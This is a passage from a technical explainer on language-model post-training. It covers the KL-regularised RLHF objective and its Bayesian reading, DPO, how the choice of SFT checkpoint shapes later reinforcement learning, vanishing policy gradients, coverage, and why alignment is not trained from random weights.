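| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities that the policy pays to depart from | SFT checkpoint | No |
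| Reward model | Scores finished responses | SFT checkpoint with a new last layer | No, its training comes earlier |
| Value model | Predicts the score of a response that is still unfinished | Reward model | Yes |

PPO uses the value model to estimate which parts of a response improved its score. If the predicted score jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 after the second sentence, that sentence probably helped. Ouyang and colleagues start the value model from the reward model, which can already score a finished response, so the value model usually descends from the SFT checkpoint too. This is one reason their reward model has only 6 billion parameters. Training one with 175 billion could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a value model.

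The copies don't all matter equally. InstructGPT's reward model came from a different branch of GPT-3 without much effect on the results, so the reward model's starting checkpoint is probably the least important. Some newer algorithms have no value model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many recent reasoning models use, instead samples several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. The reference model matters more because it appears in the objective itself.

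### The objective and its solution

RLHF maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and the KL divergence for one prompt is

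$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence between the trained model and the reference is zero when their output distributions agree and grows as they separate. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the minimum extra reward needed to justify moving one nat further from the reference.

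There are two reasons to penalize the policy for moving away from the SFT model. First, a reward model is only reliable on responses like those it was trained on, which came from the SFT model, so a policy that moves too far away may get high scores for bad text. The second reason applies even with a perfect reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without a penalty the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and it would mean that a user who asks for a poem gets the same poem every time.

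With the penalty, the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

That is, take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes a couple of lines, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a compact version. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective for a single prompt turns it into

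$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence can't fall below zero, so the objective reaches its maximum when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. Nobody can calculate $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. Reinforcement learning is a way to approach $\pi^*$ by sampling.

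### Training as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues noticed that the solution has the same form as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence for each response, and the optimal policy is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta = 1$. Then $e^{r}$ is the probability that the text is inoffensive, and the optimal policy is the original model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Other features of the model's writing change only if they are correlated with offensiveness.

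On this reading, a smaller $\beta$ means stronger evidence. The reading also distinguishes two ways training can fail. The developers may have specified the wrong posterior, through a bad reward or a bad prior, or the algorithm may not have got close to the right one.

A prior of zero stays at zero. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = 0$, then $\pi^*(y \mid x) = 0$ for any finite reward. A real network never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but the formula also limits what happens to very small ones. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, no response can gain more than a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ relative to another, so one that starts at a billionth ends below a hundred-millionth. (A policy that never produces the response in training can't earn a reward for it either, which is a separate problem.)

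The formula is better for judging which starting points make a target easy or hard to reach than for predicting how a particular run will go. It describes where training would end if it ran to completion with a network that could represent any distribution, but real runs usually stop early. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping the run once the divergence reaches a threshold. Korbak and colleagues also mention an experimental finding that their account doesn't explain, which is that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

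### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible outcomes: a good answer with reward 1, a poor answer with reward 0, and a mere continuation of the prompt, also with reward 0. The base model produces them with probabilities 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95. After SFT, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic for a base model that mostly continues text.

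The prompt, reward and penalty are the same for both models. With $\beta = 0.5$, the good answer's weight is multiplied by $e^{1/0.5} \approx 7.39$ and the other two weights don't change. Starting from the base model, the weights become 0.074, 0.04 and 0.95, which sum to 1.064, so the good answer ends with a probability of $0.074/1.064$, or about 7%. Starting from the SFT model, they become 4.43, 0.35 and 0.05, and the good answer ends with a probability of about 92%.

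| Reference model | $\beta$ | Good answer | Poor answer | Continuation | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 6.9% | 3.8% | 89.3% | 0.08 |
| SFT | 0.5 | 91.7% | 7.2% | 1.0% | 0.26 |
| Base | 0.143 | 91.7% | 0.3% | 8.0% | 3.9 |

The last row shows the base model reaching the same result. Its odds of a good answer start at 1 to 99 and have to rise about 1,100-fold, which requires lowering $\beta$ to about 0.14. The policy then moves 3.9 nats from its reference, compared with 0.26 for the SFT model.

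A developer could set $\beta$ to 0.143, but lowering it also magnifies the effect of errors in the reward. Suppose the reward model mistakenly assigns 0.5 to some odd kind of text that should get 0. That mistake multiplies the text's odds relative to other worthless responses by $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ at $\beta = 0.5$, and by $e^{3.5} \approx 33$ at $\beta = 0.143$.

The policy that goes through SFT finishes about 4.1 nats from the base model, slightly further than the one trained directly. But most of that movement comes from imitating written examples, which doesn't give the model a flawed scorer to exploit.

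The two 92% policies also fail in different ways. The penalty preserves the reference's ratio between equally rewarded outcomes, so when the policy with the base model as its reference fails, it nearly always continues the prompt. The one with the SFT reference mostly fails by giving a poor answer. The reference determines the optimum, whatever weights training starts from. If someone started the policy from the SFT weights but used the base model as the reference, with $\beta = 0.5$, full training would lower the probability of a good answer from 60% to 7%.

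### DPO from the same solution

Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a given policy would be optimal:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The usual model of human comparisons, due to Bradley and Terry, puts the probability that someone prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. This is the assumption behind the reward-model loss in RLHF. Only the difference between two rewards matters, and since both responses answer the same prompt, the awkward $\log Z(x)$ cancels. Write $\rho_\theta(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which shows how far training has raised or lowered a response's probability. Putting the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$ then gives a loss with no reward model in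 it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

Training needs no sampling or value model, but the SFT checkpoint still serves in its two most important roles, as the initial policy and as the reference.

When training starts, the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms in the DPO loss are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, however good the checkpoint is. The loss depends only on the ratios between the policy's probabilities and the reference's. Raising a preferred response from a probability of $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-39}$ therefore lowers the loss as much as raising it from 0.05 to 0.5. If the pairs contain text that the checkpoint would almost never write, DPO can fit them well while barely changing the model's ordinary output.

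For this reason, it matters which model wrote the responses in the preference pairs. In the standard procedure, the SFT model writes them and then serves as the reference. But people often want to reuse public comparisons collected from another model. If the SFT model that produced those responses isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning on only the preferred responses, then using the result as both the starting point and the reference. This brings the reference closer to the distribution that produced the data.

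The dialogue experiment in "Direct Preference Optimization" followed the paper's advice to fine-tune a base model on the chosen responses before running DPO, which amounts to SFT on half of the preference data. It used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 170,000 dialogues that each end in two responses from an unknown model. GPT-4 judged the trained model's responses to be better than the chosen responses in the test set and about as good as the best of 128 samples picked by a reward model. The effect of skipping the fine-tuning step was left to later experiments on base models.

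Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, tried to explain why DPO works poorly after weak SFT, as several groups had reported. Write $x_1$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on the preferred response and $x_2$ for the same ratio on the rejected one. They show that

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2}\right| = \frac{x_2}{x_1}.$$

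As training raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$, the ratio of the preferred response's gradient to the rejected response's gradient falls below one. The loss then pushes harder on the rejected response, so the model learns what to avoid faster than it learns what to write. The gradients also depend on the starting probabilities. If SFT has left the preferred response unlikely, DPO may be slow to raise its probability. If both responses are very likely, the gradients are small and progress stalls.

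The explanation is plausible but weaker than it looks. The asymmetry appears only when the two pushes are measured in probabilities. In log-probabilities, the form in which Rafailov and colleagues write the gradient, they are equal and opposite. Training also adjusts weights rather than individual responses, and one weight affects many responses, so neither measure shows what the network will do. The map also leaves out the reference model. When the reference model is included, standard DPO always starts from $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. Feng and colleagues ran no experiments, so their paper is best read as a hypothesis about a pattern that other people had observed.

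### When the best SFT score is the wrong guide

If the starting checkpoint matters this much, the obvious policy is to pick the one with the highest score after SFT. This also suits companies where separate teams handle SFT and reinforcement learning, since each team can work to improve its own scores. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this policy at Meta in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, using hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and more than a million GPU hours. They varied the SFT data and the number of passes over it, then trained the resulting models with GRPO on mathematics problems. They measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after the GRPO training.

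Scores before and after reinforcement learning were loosely correlated. For Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the final score. The exceptions followed a pattern. Eight passes over the same examples gave a better SFT score than two passes but a visibly worse final model. Training on only the shortest examples raised the SFT score quickly, but those models improved much less during reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-4B, a base model, SFT raised the score substantially, but more passes made the final result worse, and reinforcement learning would have done better starting from the original checkpoint.

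The solution to the KL-regularised objective suggests why this can happen. Suppose model A always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem 30% of the time. A starts with the better score, 50% against 30%. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $\beta = 0.5$, A stays at 50%, because it has no chance of solving the problems it fails and already always solves the others. B rises to 76%.

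Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, can distinguish these models even though their average scores can't. For large $k$, it would be 50% for A and practically 100% for B. Kang and colleagues found that Pass@64 predicted the final result much better than the ordinary score did. When they compared SFT datasets, its rank correlation with the final result was 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral NeMo, against about 0.7 for the ordinary score. Loss on held-out examples also predicted the final result well, as long as the models had trained on data from the same source.

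The evidence is limited to mathematics and GRPO. The Llama and Mistral checkpoints were "Instruct" versions that their developers had already instruction-tuned, so the study's SFT was a second round of tuning for those two families.

Pass@k was less reliable in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which kept the data fixed and changed the SFT loss, for example by training only on tokens that the model already found likely. With Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles, the variant that scored best after SFT produced the worst model after reinforcement learning. Ranking the variants by Pass@k at large $k$ or by majority voting did not always match their ranking after reinforcement learning either.

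They blame a mismatch between the model that wrote the SFT examples, Qwen3-8B in the puzzle experiments, and the smaller model that has to learn from them. Suppose the larger model often follows step A with steps B and C and gets the right answer. If the smaller model would almost never continue from A in that way, teaching it to write A leads it somewhere it can't finish. Their method, PEAR, therefore weights the loss on each token by how plausible the rest of the example is for the learner:

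$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_b(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})},$$

where $\pi_b$ is the model that wrote the example, $T$ is its length and $\gamma$, at most 1, shrinks the weights of early tokens. In practice they also clip the weights, because a product over thousands of tokens can become extremely large or small.

After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B scored 38.3% on puzzles if it had first been trained with PEAR, compared with 13.1% after ordinary SFT. The puzzle result is better evidence than the largest gain on mathematics, a rise from 5% to 35% in Pass@8 on the 2025 AIME, because that competition has only 30 problems and the gain amounts to about nine of them.

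### Too little SFT and too much

Several groups have looked at a plainer question, how long to run SFT before switching. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, took a 4-billion-parameter model from the *EvoLM* project and saved checkpoints as it trained on mathematics examples. Before any reinforcement learning, they looked like this:

| SFT | Training loss | Entropy per token | Pass@1 on MATH-500 | Pass@k |
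|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| Moderate (2 passes) | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Excessive (32 passes) | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. After 32 passes, entropy is close to zero, and the model nearly always puts almost all its probability on one token. This checkpoint has the best Pass@1 in the table by a small margin, so a developer who looked only at Pass@1 would choose it. But it gained far less from reinforcement learning than the moderate checkpoint did, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Its weights also moved less, even though its gradients were larger.

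Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity. To remedy it, they average the over-trained weights with those of the base model, often in equal parts, and then restore the base values of the neurons that contribute most to the over-confident predictions. This recovered much of the gain from later training. Thirty-two passes is far more than most developers would use on purpose, so the experiment is better evidence of how the damage happens than of how often it does.

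Experiments with more typical amounts of SFT point the same way. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate screens, starting reinforcement learning after one to five passes of SFT. The one-pass model started with lower rewards but finished with the highest. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model eventually collapsed during reinforcement learning when it started from the pass-1 or pass-16 checkpoint. The researchers judged the pass-8 checkpoint ready for reinforcement learning, although the pass-16 checkpoint had scored higher beforehand. At pass 16, the gap between the probabilities that the training software and the text-generating software computed for the same tokens was roughly five times larger, which makes the updates unreliable.

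Over-training during SFT isn't always harmful. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) followed one model through 4,000 steps of SFT. Its results after reinforcement learning jumped at 2,000 steps and peaked around 3,000. By 4,000 steps, the model had nearly memorised the training data, with a loss of 0.0004, but its final results were neither better nor worse. Stopping too early hurt in this study as well. Nobody has yet established when over-training is harmful.

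A high SFT score and a good final result can also go together. *PriFT* (2026) compares ordinary SFT with DFT, which gives more weight to tokens the model already assigns high probability. DFT produced the stronger SFT checkpoint, but that checkpoint gained less from reinforcement learning. The paper's method, also called PriFT, uses the pretrained model's probabilities to guide fine-tuning and kept more variety in the outputs than DFT did. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, one version of PriFT did well before reinforcement learning and finished about 5 points ahead of the best alternative after it.

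None of this has changed the usual order of stages. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SFT followed by RL as common practice and as the way to get the highest reported scores when a reliable reward is available. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) advises judging a checkpoint by its potential for further training instead of its immediate accuracy. That seems right, but there is no dependable way to measure potential with little compute. Many developers still start RL from several checkpoints and see which does best, which takes a lot of compute.

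Nearly all of these studies use tasks with checkable answers, and preference training may behave differently. *From SFT to RL* (2026) compares GRPO with preference optimisation on finding security flaws in code. The gains from GRPO shrank as SFT went on, and the model that started from the fifth pass of SFT ended 9.1% below the one that started from the third. Preference optimisation kept producing better final models as SFT got stronger. This may be because GRPO needs the model to produce varied attempts of its own, whereas DPO and similar methods learn from a fixed set of pairs. This is a single comparison in a narrow field, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the open-ended human preferences that RLHF was designed for.

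## Why alignment is not trained from random weights

Nobody trains a language model on people's judgements starting from random weights, even though pre-training takes up most of the compute in the chains described so far. A reward can only separate a model's better outputs from its worse ones, and a network with random weights produces hardly any outputs worth separating.

### The policy-gradient update

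PPO, GRPO and most other reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models are policy-gradient methods. Write $V(x;\theta)$ for the average reward of the policy's responses to a prompt $x$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,].$$

There are too many possible responses to average over, so the training software samples a few and scores them. It then changes the weights to make each sampled response more likely, in proportion to its score. The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which SFT would move the weights if $y$ were a written example. A policy-gradient step is therefore a bit like SFT on the model's own responses, with each one weighted by its reward.

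Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the expected gradient, because probabilities sum to one and so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero. But it can make the gradient estimate much less noisy. Developers usually subtract an estimate of the average reward and call the difference the advantage. PPO uses the value model's prediction as this estimate, and GRPO uses the group's mean score.

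Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an arithmetic problem and gets three right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.375, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.375. The update makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update.

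For a success rate $p$, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both right and wrong answers is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. This is 99% at a success rate of 50%, 57% at 10%, 8% at 1%, and 0.8% at 0.1%. Larger groups help when success is rare, but not too rare. At a success rate of 1%, about 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one right answer.

A network with random weights, by contrast, gives roughly equal probability to every token, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one specified ten-token answer has a probability of $(10^{-5})^{10} = 10^{-50}$. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without SFT, went through 5.3 million episodes, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. Over that many episodes, the expected number of right answers from the random network is about $5 \times 10^{-44}$. Even if $10^{18}$ different wordings counted as right,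 the chance per attempt would be $10^{-32}$.

Alignment rewards are rarely this strict. People can rank two imperfect answers, and a reward model gives partial scores. But two samples from a random network are strings of unrelated word fragments, and a person would have no grounds for preferring either. A reward model would probably score them slightly differently, so the advantages wouldn't be exactly zero. Since nothing like those strings appeared in the reward model's training data, the differences would be close to arbitrary, and the policy would learn to produce whichever gibberish scored well.

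A network with random weights would learn slowly even from a very simple reward. If it earned a point for using a full stop anywhere in a 100-token response, it would succeed in about one of every thousand attempts. Reinforcement learning could eventually teach it to use full stops, but giving helpful answers is much harder to learn.

### When the expected gradient vanishes

It's tempting to treat this as bad luck in sampling, which a developer with enough hardware could overcome. There is a second difficulty that more samples don't fix. Suppose only one answer, $y^*$, earns a reward of 1 and every other response earns 0. Then the average reward is just the probability of $y^*$, and

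$$\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x).$$

SFT on the same answer follows $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, so the policy gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by the model's current success rate. At a success rate of 50%, the policy gradient is half as long as the SFT gradient, and at $10^{-50}$ it is effectively zero, even when computed exactly.

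Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result. For rewards between −1 and 1,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\, L\, \gamma(x;\theta)\, \mathrm{STD}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,]^{2/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $\gamma$ is an upper bound on how strongly the weights can affect the network's raw token scores. STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses. If nearly all of those responses get the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, whether that reward is high or low.

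The proof splits the responses into those whose reward lies within $c$ of the average and those further away. The nearby responses contribute at most $2L\gamma c$ because their rewards differ so little. Each distant response could contribute more, but Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to $\mathrm{STD}^2/c^2$, so together they contribute at most $4L\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}^2/c^2$. Setting $c = \mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$ and adding the two contributions gives the bound.

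PPO has the same problem. Its gradient differs from the plain policy gradient by an amount that depends on how far the policy has moved within the current iteration, and at the start of each iteration the policy hasn't moved. Rescaling the updates doesn't help either. Adam, the usual optimiser, normalises the gradient for a whole batch, so the prompts with varied rewards still dominate it. With random weights, a batch might contain no such prompts, and rescaling would then mostly amplify noise.

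### The experiments on small models

Razin and colleagues measured how often a pretrained model's responses to an input all earn nearly the same reward. They tested GPT-2 and T5-base on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation tasks, and estimated the spread of rewards for each input from ten responses. In three of the datasets, many inputs had almost no spread and a low average reward. Two of these were NarrativeQA, where the task is to answer a question about a passage, and ToTTo, where it is to describe a table in one sentence. The pretrained model often just continued the input text, so all of its responses were about equally bad.

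They then trained the models with PPO and, separately, with SFT. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial spread of an input's rewards and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for SFT. On ToTTo it was 0.46 and 0.16. Reinforcement learning mostly changed the average reward of inputs whose rewards already varied, while SFT changed it for other inputs too. Across the seven datasets, reinforcement learning also did worse relative to SFT where low-spread inputs were more common.

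These correlations don't separate the effect of vanishing gradients from that of poor sampling, because both problems occur when a model never samples a good answer. The researchers therefore turned to classification tasks, which have few enough possible outputs to calculate the expected gradient exactly. They first trained three small networks, one each for handwritten digits, photographs and sentence similarity, to spread their probability over several randomly chosen labels for every example. For fine-tuning, they gave a reward of 1 for a single label and −1 for all others, and for some examples they chose a label that the first round had left out.

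With exact gradients, reinforcement learning quickly solved the examples whose rewarded label was in the first set, but it couldn't solve the others in a reasonable time. SFT solved both kinds easily. This is good evidence that the small gradient is a problem in itself. The set-up differs from starting with random weights, though, because the first round of training had made the labels outside the first set much less likely than chance. A random classifier with ten labels would pick the right one about a tenth of the time, which is enough to learn from. For a task with few possible outputs, the wrong checkpoint can therefore be a worse starting point than random weights. Free text has so many possible outputs that a random network's chance of producing a right one is far below a tenth.

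A theorem about linear models shows how fast the gap grows. It assumes that the model starts out wrong on an example and spreads its probability evenly over the wrong labels. If $s$ is the initial standard deviation of the reward, the time to learn the right label is at least on the order of $1/s^2$ for reinforcement learning and at most on the order of $\ln(1/s)$ for SFT. With rewards of 1 and −1, a one-in-a-million chance of success gives $s \approx 0.002$, so $1/s^2$ is about 250,000 and $\ln(1/s)$ is about 6. Making success a hundred times rarer multiplies the first by a hundred and adds 2.3 to the second. The theorem doesn't give the constants, so these figures compare rates of growth, not training times.

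The practical effect is clearest on NarrativeQA, where the average test reward was 0.116 after reinforcement learning alone and 0.544 after SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The researchers also tried the usual remedies for a policy that explores too little. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 made the result worse. Sampling at a higher temperature, which evens out the token probabilities, gave 0.118 at best, and a bonus for more random output gave 0.113 at best. The space of possible responses is so large that random variation rarely leads to better ones.

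If SFT helps mainly by making the rewards vary, a little of it should be enough. On NarrativeQA, SFT with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual number of steps let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. After this short phase, far fewer inputs had rewards that barely varied. A small amount of labelled data and training can therefore be enough to prepare a pretrained model for reinforcement learning.

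The models in these experiments were small even for 2023, and none of the rewards came from human feedback, as the researchers point out. All the language models in the GRUE tests were also pretrained, so the results are only indirect evidence about starting from random weights. I think they strongly support only the conclusion that it would be harder, because models pretrained on a great deal of English still got stuck, and a network without that training has even less to work with.

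### Coverage

Theorists use the word coverage for how much probability a starting model gives to good responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with the coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the KL penalty. It is roughly the number of responses one has to draw from the starting model before a good one turns up. If the best policy gives an answer half the time and the starting model gives it once in a thousand attempts, the ratio is 500.

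Their results separate the cost of judging responses from the cost of generating them. In their setting, a simplified model in which only the last layer learns, an algorithm that explores cleverly can learn from a modest number of scored responses even if coverage is poor. But finding the right responses to score still takes a lot of computation. For a small $\beta$ and enough features, they prove that any algorithm that works by sampling from the model needs at least on the order of

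$$\min\{\,C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{1/(2\beta)}\,\}$$

samples, unless it scores a sizeable share of all possible responses.

The proof considers a case with one good response hidden among a great many others. An algorithm can search blindly through settings of the weights until one favors the hidden response, which takes exponentially long, or sample from the starting model until the response appears. Better exploration can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed, but it can't make up for a starting model that almost never writes anything good. The minimum includes the second term because the KL penalty limits how far the best policy can move from its reference. With a uniform reference that gives the target response a probability of $10^{-50}$, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.009 for the optimal policy to give the right answer half the time.

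*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) gives a similar result for policy gradients. It studies linear models in which each prompt has one correct response of $N$ tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of $k$. If the base model gives that response a probability $\alpha$, the number of scored attempts needed grows roughly as $1/\alpha$. If the attempts come from a uniform distribution, the number grows as $k^N$, which is $10^{50}$ in the earlier example. The paper also proves that no other algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, so this limitation isn't specific to policy gradients.

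With a process reward, which checks after every token whether the response is correct so far, the number of attempts depends on $Nk$ instead of $k^N$. Ignoring other factors, that is about a million for ten tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, which is feasible. But somebody has to supply the checks, and for ordinary prose that means knowing which next words are acceptable at every point. A written example already contains an acceptable next word at every point, so SFT requires no guessing.

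In their analysis, the learner's weights start at zero, and the base model only supplies the sampled responses. So the learner doesn't strictly need to inherit the base model's weights, as long as a capable model writes the responses. But with rewards of 0 and 1, their update on a correct response points in the same direction as an SFT update on that response. A network with random weights trained this way would be learning to write by imitation, which the alignment stage was supposed to avoid.

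Where does coverage come from in the first place? Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that next-token prediction produces it as a side effect. They define a coverage profile,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

which is the share of responses from the distribution $\pi$ that the trained model $\hat\pi$ makes at least $N$ times too unlikely. Lower is better. They prove that a good profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling, where the model writes $N$ responses and a scorer picks the best. For methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

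Pre-training loss can be a poor guide to coverage. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the data's distribution and the model's, whereas the coverage profile describes the tail of that log-ratio. Suppose a response occurs once in 10,000 times, and a model trained on 1,000 examples never sees it and gives it zero probability. The divergence is then infinite, but coverage fails on only one response in 10,000. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. The divergence also grew with response length, while coverage hardly changed.

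More precisely, then, pre-training prepares a model for alignment by putting enough probability on good responses for sampling to find them. This works only for responses that the training data cover, and Chen and colleagues assume from the outset that the data cover good ones. If a tenth of the responses in the data are correct, a model that covers the data well will also produce correct responses often enough to learn from.

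### How much information a reward carries

A reward model trained from random weights would have to learn to interpret text from preference labels, which carry little information. A comparison between two responses has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit. A full ranking of nine responses carries at most $\log_2 9! \approx 18.5$ bits. Even if every one of the 33,207 prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data had a ranking of nine responses, the rankings would contain at most about 613,000 bits, or 77 kilobytes.

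Pre-training provides far more information, because the text gives a target at every token. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the limit on this information at about 16 bits per token at the start, when the model gives some 100,000 possible next tokens roughly equal probability, and about 3 bits for most of training. At 3 bits each, the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's first stage would supply about 18 trillion bits, nearly 30 million times the limit for InstructGPT's rankings.

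A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per episode, and it reaches that limit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it carries an average of 0.08 bits, because failure is almost always the expected result. Episodes have also become very long. Oxford AIGI estimates that reasoning models may generate 10,000 tokens or more for each reward, and agents working on long tasks perhaps a million. Generating those tokens is also slower than reading them, because a model generates a response one token at a time but can process existing text in parallel.

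By this accounting, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes supplied at most 5.3 million bits. A new network trained on ordinary text at 16 bits per token could in theory get as much information from about 330,000 tokens, the length of two or three novels, which nobody expects to be enough for it to learn English.

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, it shouldn't need many adjustable weights. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. On mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at its smallest setting, which for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model means about 3 million trainable weights. The run supplied at most 320,000 bits of information, and 3 million weights were enough only because the model's other 8 billion were already trained.

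Counting bits can also mislead, because it gives only an upper limit on what a model could learn and treats all information as equally useful. Oxford AIGI makes both points, noting that much of the text on the internet has very little value. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog essay that calls itself speculative, adds that reinforcement learning can visibly improve a model in as few as ten steps, which would be surprising if the number of bits were what mattered. It suggests that this happens because each bit from reinforcement learning concerns success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with that task.

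Reinforcement learning can do a lot for a pretrained model, because a few bits of relevant information can make a large difference when the model is already close to the desired behaviour. As the essay acknowledges, this doesn't hold for training from random weights, since learning a language takes a great many bits, however relevant each one is. The essay gives this as the reason for the growing importance of mid-training, which raises the success rate on difficult tasks before reinforcement learning begins.

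### Impossible, impractical or wasteful

Alignment from random weights is still possible in principle, since even a random network would eventually produce a right answer and the $k^N$ bound is finite. Reinforcement learning has also worked from random weights in other fields. AlphaZero learned Go and chess this way. But a board game offers at most a few hundred legal moves at a time, and when a program plays against itself, one side usually wins, so the result provides a useful training signal from the first game. Random language models can't get this signal from self-play, because answering questions is not a game they can play against each other.

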